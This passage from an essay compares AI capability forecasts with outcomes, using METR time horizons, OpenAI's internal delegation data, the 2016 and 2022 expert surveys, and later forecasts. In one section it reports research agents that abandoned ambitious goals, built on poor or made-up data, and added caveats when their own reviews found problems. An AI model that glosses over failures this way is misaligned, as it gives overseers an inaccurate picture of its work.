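The last two rows reflect the best reply to Naam, which is that METR timed people who were new to each problem, while OpenAI's and Google's researchers know their own code. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes might take a newcomer more than two and a half hours. Naam accepts that the difference may be as much as tenfold, but points out that the gaps are larger. Tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, and if insiders were only three times as fast, the remaining gaps would be 11-fold and 14-fold.

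However, the reply assumes that OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an insider would need. If it estimated an outsider's time, there is no reason to divide by ten. The projections are also uncertain because they convert a general index into a time horizon that nobody measured directly. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though the comparison isn't quite fair to Naam because OpenAI was using newer models by October.

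The gap is smaller at 50% success. A rough estimate treats OpenAI's two groups of tasks as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fits a logistic curve to each month's results:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

METR's longest horizon for a public model is 27 hours, about 12 times OpenAI's 50% horizon in October. Insiders' knowledge of their own projects could explain most of a gap that size.

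The table also supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than test-based projections implied. But the 80% figures in the table are weak evidence because they come from extending a curve fitted to tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. Google has published data for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

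Changes in what researchers delegate could also produce a growing gap. Suppose that in March they delegate only tidy three-hour tasks, and agents complete 40% of them. By October, they delegate equal numbers of tidy and messy tasks, and agents complete 70% of the tidy ones and 20% of the messy ones. The recorded success rate rises only from 40% to 45%, even though the rate on tidy tasks has risen from 40% to 70%.

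Some evidence suggests that people delegate harder work as agents improve. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But the bias could also be in the opposite direction, if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

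Naam is probably right that time horizons greatly overstate how much research work agents can do reliably without help. It is less clear that the gap is growing.

### Work that needs judgement

Real research also includes work that a program can't score, such as deciding which question to study. METR added some of this work to its November 2026 tests, which Kinniment and colleagues describe. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

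These results show that machines are behind people, but give little idea of how far. If every design fails, a model whose designs were nearly useful gets the same result as one whose designs were hopeless, so the test is too hard to separate the models, just as a saturated test is too easy. A forecaster also needs at least two measurements to estimate a rate of progress, so these tests can't yet be used to predict when machines will catch up.

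AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more detailed test. The researchers worked with the writers of two unpublished AI papers, who wrote down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the same questions, and the writers reviewed the papers the agents produced.

The researchers rejected both papers. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or made-up data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They also spent less than half of their budgets for running models, although their instructions encouraged them to use the money.

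Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written both. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the agents' records show problems that don't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as ignoring a length limit for the paper.

Machines have done somewhat better where the goal is open-ended but easy to measure. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then looked for the budget at which a model and people would achieve the same gain. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

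The break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models started from a version that volunteers had already improved through dozens of records, so easy gains were scarce. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. If people actually needed 32 hours for each 1% gain, the models would look much more competitive with the same results.

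### What experts expected in 2016 and 2022

Past forecasts are another check. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she asked a new group the same questions. Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table gives the median forecasts for some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Reached | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
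|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
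| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Not by 2023 | 2021–22 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | By 2026 | 2066 | 2037 |

The date for theorems comes from a May 2026 report in The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The 2016 forecast was therefore at least 40 years too late. The same researchers did not expect machines to match the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest until 2051. That also looks far too late, since models reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

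In 2023 the 2016 survey still looked accurate. By Alexander's count, six milestones had come early and six late, and most of the errors were small. The 2022 survey did much worse, with nine milestones reached early and none late. This is partly because all its median forecasts were for 2024 or later, so any milestone reached by the time Alexander graded it in 2023 had to count as early.

The probabilities the experts gave are better evidence that their forecasts were too slow. They had given eight of those nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. Well-calibrated forecasts would have produced only about three such surprises among 32 milestones. ChatGPT met five of the milestones within three months of the survey's end, although the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

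Some of these errors came from misjudging what machines could already do, not how fast they were improving. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that this milestone was still five years away. The order in which they expected machines to reach the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, so even experts' sense of what is hard for a machine is a poor measure of difficulty.

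Alexander suspects that many respondents simply chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for a moderately hard task. If so, the 2016 group may have been lucky that the tasks took about that long. The surveys were six years apart, and the median forecast date was three years later in the second. That shift is halfway between the zero years expected if the experts had kept to the same dates and the six expected if they had kept to the same number of years away.

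The wording of a question also had a large effect. The 2016 group gave a median date of 2061 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. No plausible error in the rate of progress explains a 77-year difference between two descriptions of nearly the same level of human performance.

### Forecasts made since 2025

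More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd was more bullish than most, but predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In log-odds, the forecast was −0.75 and the result was 2.75. The error of 3.5 units is larger than the difference between a 50% and a 95% chance of solving a problem. Mathematical ability may not have exceeded expectations by as much, because a single new skill can let a model solve many similar problems at once.

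Forecasts can also underestimate how fast revenue will grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, their combined revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra revised a month-old forecast. On 14 January, Cotra had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. At the time, the best model's horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by December.

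In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure them.

Cotra's original forecast has so far been closer than the revised one. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, three hours above Cotra's January median and about a quarter of the revised guess. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had replaced many of the tasks by then and companies had stronger unreleased models. Still, Cotra may have reacted too strongly to one noisy measurement.

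Cotra also gave a reason horizons might start to grow faster. A team can divide a six-month project into smaller jobs, which it can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If agents could do two-week tasks reliably and other agents could divide up the work, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. The time one person needs would then overstate how hard a long project is, and a colleague of Cotra's has proposed using the time a large team needs instead. Cotra doubted that dividing up the work this way would fully succeed, because splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

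### Too slow on tests and too fast at work

A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still overestimate what machines will do at work. *AI 2027* was roughly right about the 80% horizon on tests, but Naam estimates that it overstated the length of real research tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100.

One reason is that developers train models hardest on work that a computer can check, which is also what most tests contain. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to other work. Another is that a job includes steps that machines do badly, and these take up a growing share of the time as the other steps get faster. Suppose agents make 60% of a job ten times faster and don't help with the rest. The job then takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. If the agents then double their speed, the job still goes only about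 2.3 times as fast as it did originally.

This pattern has exceptions. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimates a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with AI responsible for about 80% of it, which suggests a factor of around 1.8. Revenue also grew faster than forecast. People have mostly been too optimistic about what agents do without help and too cautious about how much companies gain from supervised agents.

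To correct these forecasts, we need to know whether the human mark or the expected rate of improvement was wrong. *AI 2027*'s error about work came mainly from the human mark, because it took times measured on tidy tests and with newcomers and applied them to messy work done by insiders. Todd's FrontierMath forecast didn't use a human mark, so its error was in the expected rate of improvement on that test.

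OpenAI's records help separate two errors in the working-month projection, one in its starting point and one in its doubling time. The projection started from 27 hours and reached 167 hours around September 2027. The estimate for OpenAI's own work in October 2026 is 2 hours 13 minutes, which would have to double 6.2 times to reach 167 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as in the original projection, agents would reach 167 hours around September 2028, about a year later than projected. If horizons at work double only every five months, as they appear to have done since March, the date moves to about May 2029. Both dates are for a 50% success rate. OpenAI's two groups of tasks are too few and too long to support a date for 80% success.
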